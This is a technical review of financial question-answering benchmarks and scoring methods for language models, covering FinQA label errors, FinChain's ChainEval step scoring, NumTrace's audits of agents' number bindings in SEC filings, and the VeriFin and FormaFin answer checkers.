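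If the fund ends below the hurdle, there is no incentive fee. The matching formula in the library therefore takes the larger of zero and the calculated fee. FinQA's operations can't do this for a number that the program has just computed. A model might leave out this condition and still get $32.21 million, because the fund in the question cleared the hurdle. If the fund had earned 4%, the same program would calculate an incentive fee of -$0.74 million.

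Tang and colleagues would not catch this mistake, because they score only the final number, which must be within 0.2% of the reference. They run the code for program answers and use another model to extract the number from written reasoning. The Python solutions let people check the references and rank the questions, but nobody compares a model's program with those solutions. A program without the condition therefore gets full marks, just as the shortcut with the 42s does under execution accuracy.

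The team also reviewed 80 wrong answers for which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written programs. Of the 40 from the hardest questions, 14 used the wrong formula, 8 misunderstood the problem and 3 took the wrong number from the source. The other 15 had what the team calls calculation errors. Because software had run the programs, most of these errors were presumably in rounding, units, percentages or signs rather than in arithmetic.

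GPT-4o's score on the hardest questions rose from 83.2% to 91.6% when it could consult relevant functions from the library.

### Errors in the reference answers

Any score depends on the reference answers being right. Tang and colleagues checked 795 questions from a version of FinQA and corrected 55 answers (6.9%). They also reworded another 58 questions (7.3%) that were ambiguous or impossible to answer as written. One common problem was the phrase "the range of" some figures, which could mean the two endpoints, "70.18 to 81.05", or the difference between them, 10.87. The version of TAT-QA they checked had a similar share of wrong answers, 19 out of 288 (6.6%), but fewer unclear questions.

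Scores rose sharply after the revision. On the FinQA questions, DeepSeek-R1 went from 60.88% to 87.42%, and DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, went from 61.76% to 85.41%. Corrected labels cannot explain the whole increase. The team changed 113 of the 795 questions, which could raise a model's score by at most about 14 points, but R1 gained more than 26. The team also began to specify the unit, sign, percentage format and number of decimal places for each answer. Much of the improvement probably came from models no longer losing marks for writing 0.12 instead of 12%.

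Khatuya and colleagues found fewer faulty reference answers. They reviewed 100 of their system's FinQA errors and attributed seven to a faulty reference answer or question. Their system got about 283 test questions wrong, so this implies roughly 20 faulty questions in the whole test, or 1.7%. If 6.9% of the reference answers were wrong, as in the other review, there would be about 79.

The two teams may have used different criteria to decide whether the system or the question was at fault. In one example from Khatuya and colleagues, lease obligations fell from 148 to 124 and the question asked for the "variation". The system answered −24 and the reference answer was 24. Khatuya and colleagues counted this as a logical error by the system, but a stricter reviewer could just as well blame the question.

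Even the examples Chen and colleagues chose for their paper include a doubtful reference program. One question asks for the net change in a company's tax positions in 2014. The balance in the table rose by 17,290, from 177,947 to 195,237. The reference program then adds 157 for interest and penalties, giving 17,447. But 157 was the balance of interest and penalties at the end of 2014, down from 242 a year earlier. If interest and penalties belong in the answer at all, the program should add their change, −85, to get 17,205. Chen and colleagues blame their system's failure on a lack of financial knowledge. Its answer was wrong, but a system that answered 17,290 or 17,205 would also have been marked wrong.

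A reader can find this problem only because the annotator had to write down the program. Without it, the reference answer of 17,447 would have looked as authoritative as any other.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, systems built around general language models had passed the 2021 results. Khatuya and colleagues reached 75.32% on FinQA with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a small model trained to find the relevant facts. Shu and colleagues reached 76.81% with DeepSeek-V3 and 79.13% with GPT-4o on a harder version of the test, in which the system had to find its evidence among about 53,000 passages.

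*FINESSE-Bench* (2026) gives accuracy for several more recent models:

| Model | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79.2% | 89.1% | 93.8% |

These tests may no longer show much difference between newer models. Sonnet 4.6 is about a year newer than Sonnet 3.7 and scores only 3.6 points higher on FinQA. Label errors are a likely reason. If 7% of FinQA's reference answers are wrong, a perfect system would score about 93%. If it also lost the mark on every unclear question, it would score about 86%. These limits assume that the 795 questions Tang and colleagues reviewed are typical of the whole test. The human experts' score of 91.16% falls between the two limits, and the best model in the table is only a few points below the lower one. A further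 gain of five points could reflect either more knowledge of finance or better guesses about what the annotators meant.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. On TAT-QA, Shu and colleagues report 74.96%, about 20 points below the models in the table, but their system had to search for its evidence. On ConvFinQA, they count a conversation as correct only if every answer in it is right. They also say the test set has 421 conversations, while Khatuya and colleagues say it has 434 and that 421 is the size of the development set, which researchers use while they build a system.

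### Whether anyone still scores the program

Python programs are harder to score than FinQA's, which are short formulas that software can simplify and compare. Python code can contain conditions, loops and calls to other software, and no general procedure can decide whether two such programs always give the same result. ConvFinQA's official test still requires programs in its own format. Khatuya and colleagues' system writes Python, so they used the development set instead and reported only execution accuracy.

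Other recent evaluations have also dropped the program score. Tang and colleagues have a reference program for every question but do not use it for scoring. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, score FinQA by the final number alone, "without requiring a generated program". Scoring only the answer makes it easier to compare systems that write code with systems that don't. It also helps explain why the paper on FinChain, a later benchmark, criticizes FinQA for supervising only final answers, which FinQA's creators had meant to avoid.

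Shu and colleagues are an exception, reporting program accuracy of 73.58% and execution accuracy of 76.81% for their full system. But their program scores are weak evidence about the quality of the calculations. They do not explain how they compared Python with FinQA's reference programs, and they give program scores even for a baseline that simply asks a language model the question. Program and execution accuracy also differ by 2.9 to 3.2 points for all nine systems they compare, which is surprising for systems that work so differently.

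A tester could run the model's program and the reference program on altered inputs and compare the results instead of the code. Changing one 42 to 45 would expose the shortcut in FinQA, and lowering the hedge fund's return to 4% would expose the missing condition. This method would also accept valid alternative programs more often than comparing symbols would, but the tester would need to change related numbers together, such as a segment and the total in the two-segment example.

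### Programs that check other answers

A program can also check an answer that was produced without one. Guo and colleagues tested the alternative of asking the model to check its own work, using three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on FinQA and two other financial benchmarks. A general instruction to verify and revise the draft lowered accuracy on FinQA. Across the three benchmarks, it repaired 8.1% of the facts that the drafts had missed or got wrong and damaged 6.7% of those they had got right.

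Whether such a revision is worthwhile depends on how bad the draft is. If a share m of the required facts is missing or wrong, and revision repairs a share f of those and damages a share d of the rest, the expected gain is:

G(m) = m × f − (1 − m) × d

The gain is positive only when m is greater than d / (f + d). With the rates above, that threshold is 6.7 / 14.8, or about 45%, so a draft would have to be wrong about nearly half of the required facts before a general request to check it did more good than harm. The team's own method, which revises only when it predicts a benefit and limits what the model may change, repaired 14.6% and damaged 2.1%.

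*FormaFin* (2026) describes a check that uses a separate program to test answers about loan covenants, which are conditions a borrower has to meet, such as keeping debt below four times annual earnings. A small language model turns the covenant into a formula, and software calculates the answer from it. The checker accepts another model's answer if it matches this result and flags it otherwise.

Between 99.0% and 99.9% of the answers that the checker accepted were correct, including 99.0% of those from a model that answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly. The formulas caught at least 98% of the open models' errors and 95.6% of a stronger commercial model's errors, but they also wrongly flagged about 5% of correct answers. Limiting the check to clauses on which two separately generated formulas provably agreed reduced false flags to at most 0.8% and still covered 89% of the questions.

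These results are much better than those from self-checking, but covenants suit the method unusually well because the loan agreement defines both the ratio and the limit. The small model mostly has to translate the stated formula. A question about how significant a segment is to a company doesn't define the measure, so a checker could choose the same unsuitable denominator as the agent and accept the agent's answer.

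## Benchmarks that score each reasoning step

FinQA's program accuracy marks a whole program right or wrong, so a solution with one error at the end scores the same as one that is wrong from the start. Scoring each step gives partial credit and can also cover written reasoning. Xie, Orel and colleagues introduced FinChain, a finance benchmark of this type, in *FINCHAIN* (2025) and revised it in 2026.

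### From templates to test questions

FinChain's questions come from 290 templates, five for each of 58 topics in 12 areas such as corporate finance, risk management and crypto finance. Each template is a short Python program that fills the blanks in a question with random names and numbers, then calculates each step and the final answer. Because the numbers are new each time, a model can't rely on recalling an answer from its training data.

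One basic template asks how much interest an investment earns with quarterly compounding. For $4,000 invested at 6% a year for two years, the reference solution has two steps:

1. Future value: 4,000 × (1 + 0.06/4)^8 = $4,505.97
2. Interest: 4,505.97 − 4,000 = $505.97

Advanced templates average about four steps. Language models helped write the templates, so ten financial experts reviewed them. They found and corrected faults in 29 of the 290 templates, including five that used the wrong formula. All ten experts looked at the first 20 templates, but only one checked each of the others, so some faults may remain.

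Xie and colleagues generated ten questions from each template, or 2,900 in total, and tested 26 models. They asked each model to number its steps.

### How ChainEval scores a solution

Their score, ChainEval, compares the model's steps with the reference steps as follows:

1. **Similarity of meaning.** Software turns the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comparing two lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
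2. **Match of results.** A pair of steps gets 1 if the model's number is within 5% of the reference number, and 0 otherwise.
3. **Product.** Multiplying the similarity by the match gives the score for the pair, so a well-worded step with the wrong number gets 0.
4. **Alignment.** A method called dynamic time warping pairs the two sequences of steps without changing their order. It can match one step to several, and it chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost. The alignment score is 1 minus the average cost per pair.
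5. **Weighting.** The final answer gets 1 if it is within 5% of the reference and 0 otherwise. The overall score is then:

ChainEval = 0.9 × step alignment + 0.1 × final answer

A solution with a step alignment of 0.70 therefore scores 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.73 if its answer is right and 0.63 if it is wrong. A wrong answer usually lowers the score by more than 0.1, because the last step also fails to match and reduces the alignment.

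### Rankings by steps and by answers

The table shows average results for eight of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | ChainEval (out of 100) | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67.17 | 80.28% |
| GPT-5 | 66.57 | 82.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.04 | 84.34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.34 | 84.66% |
| Mathstral | 59.87 | 54.03% |
| Fin-R1 | 58.14 | 52.76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.22 | 28.97% |
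| MetaMath | 7.93 | 23.97% |

ChainEval's step scores and final-answer scores both separate strong models from weak ones. Across the 25 models that took the full test, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. But among the 11 models with the highest ChainEval scores, the correlation is −0.79. GPT-4.1 leads on final answers, while GPT-5-mini has the highest ChainEval score but the fewest right answers of those 11.

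GPT-5-mini may reason better but make more mistakes at the end, or it may just word its steps more like the reference solutions, which raises the similarity score. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 shared more words with those solutions than any other model. Wording also helps explain why no model scores above 68 on ChainEval although several get 84% of the answers right, since even a perfect calculation loses marks if it is phrased differently from the reference. The top 11 models are only 2.1 points apart on ChainEval, so a small effect of wording could change their order.

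To test ChainEval, Xie and colleagues had financial experts rate 100 responses from five models answering the same 20 questions. The experts marked the reasoning and the final answer separately, each out of five. Their marks for the answer predicted their marks for the reasoning much better than ChainEval did, with a correlation above 0.94 compared with 0.655.

The 0.94 would probably be lower among similar models. The five models ranged from MetaMath to GPT-5, and almost any two measures of quality will agree across such a wide range. The experts could also see the reference answer, so they may have marked the reasoning down when the answer was wrong. ChainEval's 0.655 may be too high as well, because Xie and colleagues chose the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to maximize agreement with expert ratings. Still, a firm choosing among strong models would learn more from the share of right answers, and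 could use the step scores to decide which solutions to read.

### Step scores for a single answer

The steps behind a wrong answer can show where the mistake happened, which often determines how to fix it. Xie and colleagues classified the errors that six models made on the same 200 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors in 29.5% of its solutions. Most were calculation errors (18% of all solutions), which a calculator could largely prevent. GPT-5-mini made errors in 19.5% of its solutions, and about half of these were conceptual. In one, it changed a portfolio's total value while rebalancing it, a mistake that a calculator would not have prevented.

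Even people can struggle to find the faulty step. In the published example of a calculation error, GPT-5-mini multiplies 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 and gets 6,693,751.51. The example is labeled "incorrect multiplication", but the product is correct. The reference total is about $6.68 million, so the difference must come from an earlier step or from rounding.

ChainEval also needs a reference solution, which a live question doesn't have. Guan and colleagues tested checkers that work without one on 357 multi-step answers, 190 of them wrong. A language model acting as judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers, while their own system, FinVerify, accepted 21. Those 21 made up 23% of the 90 answers FinVerify accepted. FinVerify also rejected 65 of the 167 right answers, compared with 12 for the judge, and gave no verdict on 67 of the 357.

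### Good solutions that lose marks

ChainEval can give a wrong method a higher score than a right one. The table shows ChainEval's scores for four solutions to the compound-interest question, assuming a similarity of 0.8 for every pair of steps and a cost of 1 minus the pair's score.

| Solution | Future value | Interest | Step alignment | Final answer | ChainEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly compounding, as in the reference | $4,505.97 | $505.97 | 0.80 | Right | 0.82 |
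| Annual compounding | $4,494.40 | $494.40 | 0.80 | Counted as right | 0.82 |
| Quarterly compounding in one step | Not stated | $505.97 | 0.40 | Right | 0.46 |
| Simple interest | $4,480.00 | $480.00 | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.36 |

The solution with annual compounding uses the wrong formula, but it gets full credit for both of its numbers because they are within 5% of the reference. The one-step solution correctly calculates 4,000 × (1.015^8 − 1) but loses nearly half its marks because it omits the future value.

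A change of order can have a similar effect. In one advanced template, an investor adds a second deposit partway through. The reference calculates the future value of the first deposit, then that of the second. Starting with the second is equally valid, but the alignment must keep the steps in order, so it cannot match both.

*LogiNumSynth* (2025), a benchmark for general logical and numerical reasoning, avoids this problem by counting a different route as correct whenever it leads to the right answer. But this rule would also accept bad routes, such as the FinQA shortcut that left out the value per share.

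The way software parses a response can also affect the score. Xie and colleagues' software looks for labels such as "Step 1", and if there are none, a language model splits the text into steps. The language model is also instructed to take the last number in the solution as the final answer. If a solution ends "she earns $505.97 in 2 years", following that instruction literally gives an answer of 2.

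Length limits are probably a bigger problem. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens wherever the limit could be set, which is short for a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 got only 28.97% of FinChain's answers right, although it did far better on Tang and colleagues' revised FinQA questions, which are not obviously easier. The small reasoning model Qwen-3 scored 32.28%, about half the score of its predecessor, Qwen-2.5. Many of these responses may have hit the limit before reaching an answer, in which case the low scores are a poor measure of the models' reasoning.

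### Audit materiality as a scoring tolerance

Xie and colleagues justify the 5% tolerance by comparing it with materiality, the size at which an error in a financial figure could change a user's decision. They note that auditors commonly set this threshold at 5% to 10% of a base such as earnings.

Auditors use such a threshold to judge errors against the accounts as a whole, and a percentage of earnings can be a much smaller percentage of another figure. Suppose a company has revenue of $1,400 million and a profit of $70 million. Five percent of profit is $3.5 million, so an error of 0.25% in revenue could be material. ChainEval would accept a revenue figure that was wrong by $70 million, which equals the company's entire profit. Auditors also don't rely on the percentage alone. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 that a smaller misstatement can be material, for example if it turns a loss into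 a profit.

A 5% tolerance also lets through some common mistakes. If a company's revenue rises from $1,250 million to $1,300 million, growth is 4%. Dividing the increase by the later figure gives 3.85%, which is 3.8% below the right answer and would pass. The same mistake passes whenever growth is below about 5.3%.

Some tolerance is necessary because of rounding. Xie and colleagues varied the tolerance and compared the resulting scores with the experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.54 with no tolerance, 0.60 at 1%, 0.64 at 5% and 0.59 at 75%. This suggests that the choice of tolerance makes little difference to average agreement with experts. A tolerance that accepts an answer 75% too high is almost certainly too loose for finance, yet its correlation was close to that at 5%, so the experiment is weak evidence that 5% is small enough for a particular figure.

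*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter tolerance of 0.2% for 30 calculation problems, and also checked the unit at each step. Every step and the final answer count equally. In one problem, the model has to value a company's shares, starting from a cash flow of 620 million yuan that will grow by 2.3% a year. The reference answer is 33.02 yuan a share, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer of 33.03 passed. A model that left out the first year's growth would get 32.18, which is 2.5% too low. That answer would fail this test but pass one with a 5% tolerance.

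Even under stricter marking, a model's score can still depend on how it reports its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% on these problems in one agent program and 65% in another. Its knowledge of finance was the same in both, so the agent program must have affected how it calculated or what it wrote down.

### RusFinChain and graded credit

Arabov (2026), in *RusFinChain*, adapted the method to Russian, with 5,280 questions on 172 topics in 17 areas. Arabov also wanted to avoid a sharp cut-off, since a score that accepts an error of 4.9% and rejects one of 5.1% treats two nearly identical answers as opposites. One of the new scores therefore reduces the credit gradually. If δ is the relative error, the credit is:

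exp(−δ² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly credit falls, and is 0.15 for steps and 0.05 for the final answer.

| Error | Credit in ChainEval | RusFinChain, step | RusFinChain, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 6% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

This distinguishes small errors from large ones, but it is even more lenient on intermediate steps. A step with no number gets 0.5, so a model can score higher by leaving a number out than by giving one that is more than about 18% wrong.

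The other main change is that the alignment can match each step to several others, with more weight on the closest matches, instead of making one pairing in a fixed order. A model that calculates the second deposit first would therefore no longer lose marks for the order.

Arabov tested eight small open-weight models on 1,000 of the questions. They averaged about 0.65 on a version of the original step score, but only 29% of their final answers were right. Arabov concludes that the models often get the structure of the reasoning right and then fail in the final calculation.

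A simpler explanation for the gap is that this step score allowed errors of up to 15%, compared with 5% for the final answer, and that mistakes accumulate over several steps. If a model has a 65% chance of getting each of three independent steps right, it gets all three right only 27% of the time, even though the last step is no harder than the others.

The new scores correlate more strongly than the older step score with whether the final answer is right (up to 0.48, compared with 0.385). Arabov takes this as evidence that the new scores are better measures. But anyone with the reference solution can check the final answer directly, and a step score that matched the result of that check perfectly would add no information. Expert ratings of the reasoning would be a better test, and Arabov has begun a small study of this kind.

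Some published examples also conflict with the scoring rules. One model calculated a tax bill of 25,705 rubles instead of 25,805.26. The error is 0.4%, well within the 5% tolerance, yet the answer is marked wrong. If other answers were marked wrong in the same way, the share of right answers under the stated rule is higher than 29%. In another example, the reference solution gives 58,123.45 rubles for an investment that would actually grow to 58,011.08. The 5% tolerance hides this mistake because a model with the correct answer still passes.

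### Searching for data and making decisions

FinChain and RusFinChain questions contain every number needed to answer them, so a model can't read the wrong row of a table or use an outdated filing. The numbers are random and can describe situations that would not arise in practice. One RusFinChain question concerns an option to buy a share for 73.51 rubles when the share is worth 115.19. The option is worth at least 41.68 rubles, but the question gives its price as 33.33. An analyst would suspect an error in the data. The reference solution subtracts 41.68 from 33.33 and reports the negative result as zero.

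*FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing step with 3,350 questions that require a system to find the data online. One question is what IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets was between 2019 and 2021. The benchmark scores the formula, the data, the calculation and the final answer separately. Most models got more than 70% of the formulas right, but the best system got only about 40% of the final answers right, mainly because collecting the data was difficult. The separate scores show where systems fail, which a single average like ChainEval could hide.

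In some searches, a mistake at the start makes every later step useless. A system might have to find the liquor company with the highest quarterly revenue, then the date of an event at that company, and then a market figure for that date. If it picks the wrong company, it can do the remaining steps correctly and still return the wrong figure.

*FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 questions that require between one and six such steps. A right final answer earns full marks however the system reached it, while a wrong one earns at most half marks, depending on how many intermediate answers were right. This puts much more weight on the final answer than ChainEval does. With six reference steps, a solution that matched the first five perfectly and failed the last would score 0.75 on ChainEval but earn at most half marks on FinHopper. The best model scored 67.3% overall, compared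 with 81.7% for human experts. On six-step questions, the model scored 31.1% and the experts 64.4%.

*RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 205 invented risk management problems. A response passed only if every required part was right. The strongest models passed 80.0% to 90.2% of the problems. Some failures were only omissions from the report, but in others the model calculated the intermediate figures correctly and then made the wrong decision.

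Errors of this kind can have serious consequences even when most of the steps are right. Suppose a bank has $50 million of liquid assets to cover $45 million of outflows in a crisis. Its coverage is 111%, above the usual minimum of 100%. If a downgrade means that $8 million of the assets no longer count, coverage falls to 93%. If a model leaves out the downgrade, its division of 50 by 45 can be correct while its answer wrongly puts the bank above the minimum.

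## Audits of where each reported number comes from

FinQA and FinChain give a system the right page or even the right numbers. An agent that searches real filings has to find them itself, and it can copy a number exactly and still give the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues asked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, a number that appears in a holdings report but covers only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares, spread across the reports of three firms.

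This is a right-number-wrong-account error. The agent copied or calculated the number correctly but misstated what it measures. A reviewer who only checks that 256 appears in the filing will accept the answer. Zhu and colleagues built the NumTrace benchmark (October 2026) to measure how often this happens.

### Questions with hidden rules

NumTrace has 540 questions about 2,163 documents, almost all of them filings with the SEC. Only 120 of the questions concern ordinary financial statements. Another 200 concern deferred compensation, which is pay that executives have earned but will receive later. The remaining 220 concern Form 13F, on which large investment managers report their shareholdings each quarter.

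The 13F questions are hard because the meaning of a number depends on rules that the filing does not print next to it:

- **Unit.** Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until January 3, 2023, and in dollars from then on.
- **Amendments.** A later filing may replace the original list of holdings or add to it.
- **Group membership.** Affiliated managers can split their holdings among several reports. A group total includes another firm's shares only if a column in that firm's report ties them to the group.

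The agents worked from a fixed copy of the documents. For each question they could run six searches, each returning five passages. They never saw the reference answers.

### Three verdicts for each number

Software gives every number in an agent's report three separate verdicts:

- **Value** passes if the digits match those at the cited place. For a calculated number, the agent must have copied the inputs correctly and done the arithmetic correctly.
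- **Binding** passes if the number has the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the answer claims for it.
- **Support** passes if the cited source is an authoritative filing that nobody has since replaced, and it backs both the number and its binding.

The figure of 256 shares passes on value. It fails on binding because the shares belong to one firm, and on support because the cited row does not give the group's total. The table shows three more errors that pass on value but fail on binding.

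| Question | Agent's answer | What the number measures | Binding failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil's debt due within one year | $4,892 million | Only the long-term debt due within one year; the full amount is $4,955 million | Concept |
| Microsoft's current portion of long-term debt at the end of fiscal 2026 | $7,832 million | The amount in a first-quarter report; the year-end amount is $9,227 million | Period |
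| A deferred-compensation amount at JPMorgan | $0.54 million | $542 | Unit |

The JPMorgan answer is about a thousand times too large, but it passes the value check because that check ignores scale. Zhu and colleagues treat scale as part of what a number means, so they count the mistake as a binding error. Other researchers might reasonably call it a wrong value.

### The right-number-wrong-account rate

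For each scored number i, let V_i be 1 if the value check passes and 0 if it fails, and let B_i be the same for binding. With N scored numbers, the right-number-wrong-account rate is:

rate = (1/N) × Σ V_i × (1 − B_i)

Each term is 1 only when a number passes the value check but fails the binding check. The rate is therefore the share of numbers that a reviewer would wrongly accept after checking only the digits and the arithmetic.

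The share of reported numbers that pass the value check but fail the binding check can't be calculated from the two pass rates alone. Suppose two agents each report 100 numbers, and 90 of each agent's numbers pass each check. If one agent fails both checks on the same ten numbers, its share is 0%, because the value check already catches every bad number. If the other fails the value check on ten numbers and the binding check on ten different ones, its share is 10%. A benchmark that merges the two checks into a single pass or fail can't distinguish either agent from others with the same total.

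### What three agents got wrong

The audit covered agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored numbers | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Value passes | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Binding passes | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Support passes | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
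| Share of failing numbers with this error | 81.8% | 77.2% | 67.5% |

Most of the agents' numbers that failed a check were correct figures attached to the wrong account. The agents rarely miscopied a number or got a sum wrong, so checking their digits against the filings would have caught few of their mistakes.

The size of that majority depends partly on what counts as a binding error. If an agent does its arithmetic correctly but gets a different result from the reference, the scorer records a binding error on concept, because the inputs or the formula must have been wrong. Many people would call that a wrong answer instead. Without those cases, the shares in the last row fall to 72%, 62% and 54%, still more than half for every agent.

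The errors are concentrated in one type of question.

| Share of numbers with the right binding | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.2% | 99.3% | 92.5% |
| Deferred compensation | 99.0% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| One manager's holding | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| A manager's three largest holdings | 89.7% | 91.7% | 64.2% |
| A group's total holding | 48.5% | 41.9% | 43.0% |

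Questions about group totals make up 11% of all questions but 44% of the errors in which the agent gave a correct figure from the wrong account. In half of those group-total errors, the agent gave one firm's holding as the total, as with Point72. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported that the Prudential group held 23,240,649 Broadcom shares, but that was the holding of one member, Jennison Associates. The group held 28,526,203.

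The true failure rate on group totals is uncertain because the questions cover only nine groups. Claude Opus 5.5's share of correct bindings could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 68%. The questions are also easier than they sound, because in 24 of the 60, no other firm's shares count toward the total, so an agent that ignores the group still gives the right figure.

Some of the errors come from the search tool. In a separate test with standard queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of questions, but only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent that lacks the evidence can decline to answer. The Claude and GPT agents declined to give about 17% and 18% of the requested figures, compared with 3% for the DeepSeek agent. DeepSeek answered more of the questions that the others declined, which may explain part of its lower score.

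### Comparison with a reference answer

An ordinary benchmark would have caught most of these errors. In 337 of the 374 right-number-wrong-account errors that had a numerical reference answer, the agent's answer differed from the reference. But the comparison doesn't show why. It would mark the Point72 answer wrong, just as it would if the agent had misread a digit or divided by the wrong number. A developer needs to know the cause, because a better calculator won't help an agent that doesn't know which firms belong to a group.

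In the other 37 errors, the agent's answer matched the reference answer by luck. One question was about the limit on how much salary Apple's executives could defer, as stated in the company's fiscal 2022 proxy statement. The agent took the 50% limit from the fiscal 2024 statement. The limit had not changed, so the answer was right, but the same method would give a wrong answer for any company that had changed its limit.

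In live use there is no reference answer, so a firm may instead check automatically whether the number appears in the cited source. That check would have accepted 256. By definition, it accepts every error where the number is right but the account is wrong, except perhaps where the agent changed the scale.

Zhu and colleagues did not test any method that works without reference answers. They suggest that a future system should release a number only if its record shows the right binding, established from XBRL facts and filing rules.

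### Errors in the scorer

The first version of the NumTrace scorer gave Claude Opus 5.5 a binding pass rate of 70.8%. Zhu and colleagues then examined a sample of 224 failures and found that 172 were the scorer's mistakes. For example, it mishandled time periods written in ordinary words and counted some refusals as missing answers. They fixed 18 kinds of fault, and the pass rate rose to 93.8% without any change to the agent's answers, the reference answers or the documents.

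The first version of the automatic audit overstated how many of the agent's numbers referred to the wrong thing, putting the share at nearly three in ten. The corrected figure is about one in sixteen. A firm therefore needs to check an automatic audit's accuracy before using it to accept or reject an agent. In a new sample of 78 failures, only two were scoring errors.

The team froze the scorer at that point and asked a financial analyst with seven years of experience to check 360 of the agents' numbers against the filings. Weighted to represent all scored numbers, the analyst's labels gave an overall binding pass rate of 88.0%, close to the scorer's 90.6%. But the analyst considered about 20% of the scorer's binding failures to be correct and about 5% of its passes to be wrong.

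| Binding pass rate in the reviewed sample, weighted | Scorer | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.0% | 80.7% |

The scorer was most accurate overall for Claude Opus 5.5, whose answers the team had used to fix it. The sample is too small to show that this was the cause, but a scorer can easily become better suited to one agent's phrasing. The analyst's review also suggests that the results for group totals are too favorable. The analyst judged that 11 of 14 group totals the scorer had passed on binding were wrong.

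The analyst saw labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the verdicts. Nobody measured how often a second analyst would have agreed. The reference answers also depend on 216 rules, 194 of which are the team's own choices rather than official requirements. An independent programmer who followed the written rules got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled figures. This is good evidence that the code follows the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are right.

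The pass rates also leave out many numbers. The scorer could not assess 37% of the numbers the Claude agent wrote, mainly because the cited source had no fact to compare them with. It could not assess 21% of DeepSeek's numbers and 4% of GPT's. Because coverage differed so much, Zhu and colleagues decline to rank the agents. Each agent also answered each question only once. None could browse freely, so an agent with better search tools might do much better.

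### Checking a number before release

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built a checker that needs no reference answer. It works on answers to questions about company filings, in four steps:

1. **Plan.** A language model reads the question and passages from the filing. It proposes a formula and the inputs, with their periods and units.
2. **Inputs.** Software looks up each input among the filing's XBRL facts. It normally uses the tagged value even if the model read a different number on the page.
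3. **Formula.** Software accepts a formula only from an approved source. This can be the question itself, the filing's XBRL record of how its subtotals add up, a registry of standard financial metrics or a definition in the filing's text.
4. **Test.** Z3, a program that determines whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true together, receives the inputs, the formula and the answer.

Suppose someone asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The filing tags research and development at $34,550 million and selling, general and administrative expenses at $27,601 million. For an answer v, in millions, the conditions are:

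x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, total = x₁ + x₂, |total − v| ≤ 0.5

The 0.5 allows for rounding to the nearest million. An answer of 62,151 meets all the conditions, so the result is "Verified". An answer of 57,467, the previous year's total, cannot meet them, so the result is "Violated". If the software cannot find an input or an approved formula, it abstains.

Ordinary subtraction would work just as well for a calculation this simple, but a solver is more useful when a check fails because it can list the conflicting conditions. More importantly, VeriFin does not take its inputs or formula from the answer it is testing, so it might catch an agent that used the wrong year.

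### How often VeriFin errs and abstains

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. They wrote the 600 questions in the first set, XBRLFiling, from the annual reports of 28 US companies. The other two sets were 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench, a set of analysts' questions about real filings, and 403 from TAT-DQA, which covers tables and text in financial reports. The table shows the results for the most accurate of the six models and for a small, weak one.

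| Answers from | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 (30%) |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 (20%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XBRLFiling (600) | 35 | 0 | 73 | 10 (2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FinanceBench (67) | 10 | 0 | 7 | 34 (51%) |
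| Qwen2.5-7B | TAT-DQA (403) | 62 | 0 | 71 | 152 (38%) |

VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set. Other checkers did much worse on answers from weaker models. For answers from Qwen3-30B on XBRLFiling, a language model acting as judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right ones.

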